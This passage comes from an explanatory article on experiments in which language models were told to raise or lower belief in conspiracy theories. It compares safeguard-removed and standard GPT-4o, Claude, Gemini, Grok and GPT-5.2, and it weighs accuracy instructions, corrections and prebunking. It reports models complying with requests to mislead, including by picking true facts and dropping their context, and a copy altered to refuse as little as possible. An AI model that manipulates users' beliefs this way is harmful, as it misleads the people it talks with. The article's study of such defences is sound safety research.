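| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The standard safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference. The model with safeguards tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations, as often as the version without them. Participants also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than those against them. But very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory. With the altered model, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points in that case, compared with 7 per cent when it argued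 in favour.

The instruction to use only accurate claims cut the harmful effect by 62 per cent. It cut the beneficial effect by only 15 per cent, and that smaller reduction could be due to chance. A good defence should produce this pattern. The experiment had no separate registered plan and compared people recruited at different times, but neither limitation easily explains such a large drop in the harmful effect.

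Part of the drop came from the about 15 per cent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its usual effect by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. An accuracy rule therefore has the same weakness as a lesson on manipulation techniques. It also offers little help with ordinary political disputes, where both sides can draw on true facts. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the conspiracy theories in these experiments as false.

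GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, mostly refused to mislead people, even without special instructions to refuse. When told to raise belief in the theory, the model argued for it in only 21 per cent of conversations and against it in 63 per cent, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three models complied in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations. All four have since been superseded, but GPT-5.2's results show that a developer can build a powerful model that resists such instructions.

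Corrections also worked. After the altered version of GPT-4o had promoted a theory, participants read that the AI might have misled them, then talked to a second model, which had the transcript and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 below. But the correction came minutes after the false claims. Participants also first had to confirm that they understood they had probably seen false information, which made the expected answer clear. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to find the people a chatbot had misled.

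The strongest warning in the economics trial reduced persuasion by 28 per cent. If 12 per cent of people watched a video that worked as well as that warning, persuasion across the population would fall by about 3.4 per cent. A limit as strong as the accuracy instruction would achieve the same reduction if it applied to one in eighteen misleading conversations.

However, people who want to mislead others can choose their model. They would leave an accuracy instruction out of their own prompts, so the developer would have to build the limit into the model. Even a built-in limit doesn't restrict someone who runs an altered copy, such as the one in the first experiment, which the research organisation FAR.AI had trained to refuse as little as possible. It also doesn't protect users from a developer who wants to mislead them. In these cases, the defence has to come from the user, the platform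 that carries the message or a later correction.

Costello and colleagues also found an asymmetry that could slow the spread of false beliefs. They asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, though nobody published the posts. When the model argued against the theory, the share of people who said they would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued in favour, the share rose by less than 9 points, which was not quite significant, even though belief had moved at least as far as when the model argued against it. People may be more cautious about expressing a belief in public than about adopting it.

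### Is misinformation like a virus?

Supporters value prebunking because it can protect people before a falsehood does damage, and because nobody has to decide which claims are true. Roozenbeek and colleagues point out that fact-checks miss many people who saw the original claim, and that false information can keep influencing people after a correction. Their videos worked about equally well for people with different politics, education and thinking styles. They also cite an experiment in which inoculation videos made people more resistant to both radical Islamist and Islamophobic content, which suggests one lesson can protect against several kinds of manipulation.

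The philosopher Dan Williams rejects the comparison with vaccines in a review of van der Linden's book *Foolproof* for Boston Review. Williams argues that misleading claims, unlike viruses, have no structure that scientists can identify, because whether a claim is true depends on the world and not on its wording. People also often seek out misinformation that supports what they want to believe, whereas nobody wants to catch a virus.

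Williams finds that most of the techniques taught in *Bad News*, including emotional language, polarisation and conspiracy theories, also appear in reliable content. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is highly emotional, and senior members of the Catholic Church did conspire to hide child abuse. One of the most effective ways to mislead people is to select true stories that all support the same conclusion, and readers can't detect this selection from any single story.

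Van der Linden replies in the *Science* feature that people judge more accurately as they learn several markers of misinformation, and that they are right to trust an alarmist headline a little less even when it comes from a reputable newspaper. The first point answers part of the objection, because a marker can be useful without being conclusive if it is more common in misleading content than in sound content. How much more common it is has to be measured, and can't be determined from Williams's examples. But the objection is strongest for language models, which can mislead people by selecting facts, without using any of the markers.

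Another of Williams's arguments, that people are stubborn and, if anything, too sceptical, applies less well to AI. Williams notes that the 1950s panic about brainwashing, which inspired McGuire, began with just 21 American prisoners who chose to go to China after the Korean War. Yet in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a single conversation moved uncertain people by 12 to 23 points towards theories that were mostly false. People who are hard to move with the headlines and advertisements Williams had in mind may be much easier to move with a conversation that answers each of their doubts.

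Prebunking doesn't seem clearly better than other ways of training the public. In a comparison described in the feature, more than 33,000 people received one of nine interventions or none, then rated true, false and misleading headlines. Lisa Fazio, who led the study, says inoculation did better than about half of the other interventions at discouraging people from sharing misinformation, and about as well as the others at helping them tell true headlines from false ones. The political scientist Thomas Wood sums up the results this way: "All of them work a little bit, but none of them work that well."

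Another criticism, made in the feature by the social scientist Sandra González-Bailón, is that inoculation "puts all the pressure on the individual" while platforms go on profiting from the spread of misinformation. Van der Linden agrees that "hard, structural solutions" are also needed, and says that companies such as Meta often ask for a fix that won't reduce engagement. In principle, a company can both pay for prebunking and change its product. But a developer may be tempted to rely on the public's defences before anyone has shown that they work, as Google DeepMind partly does in its security recommendations.
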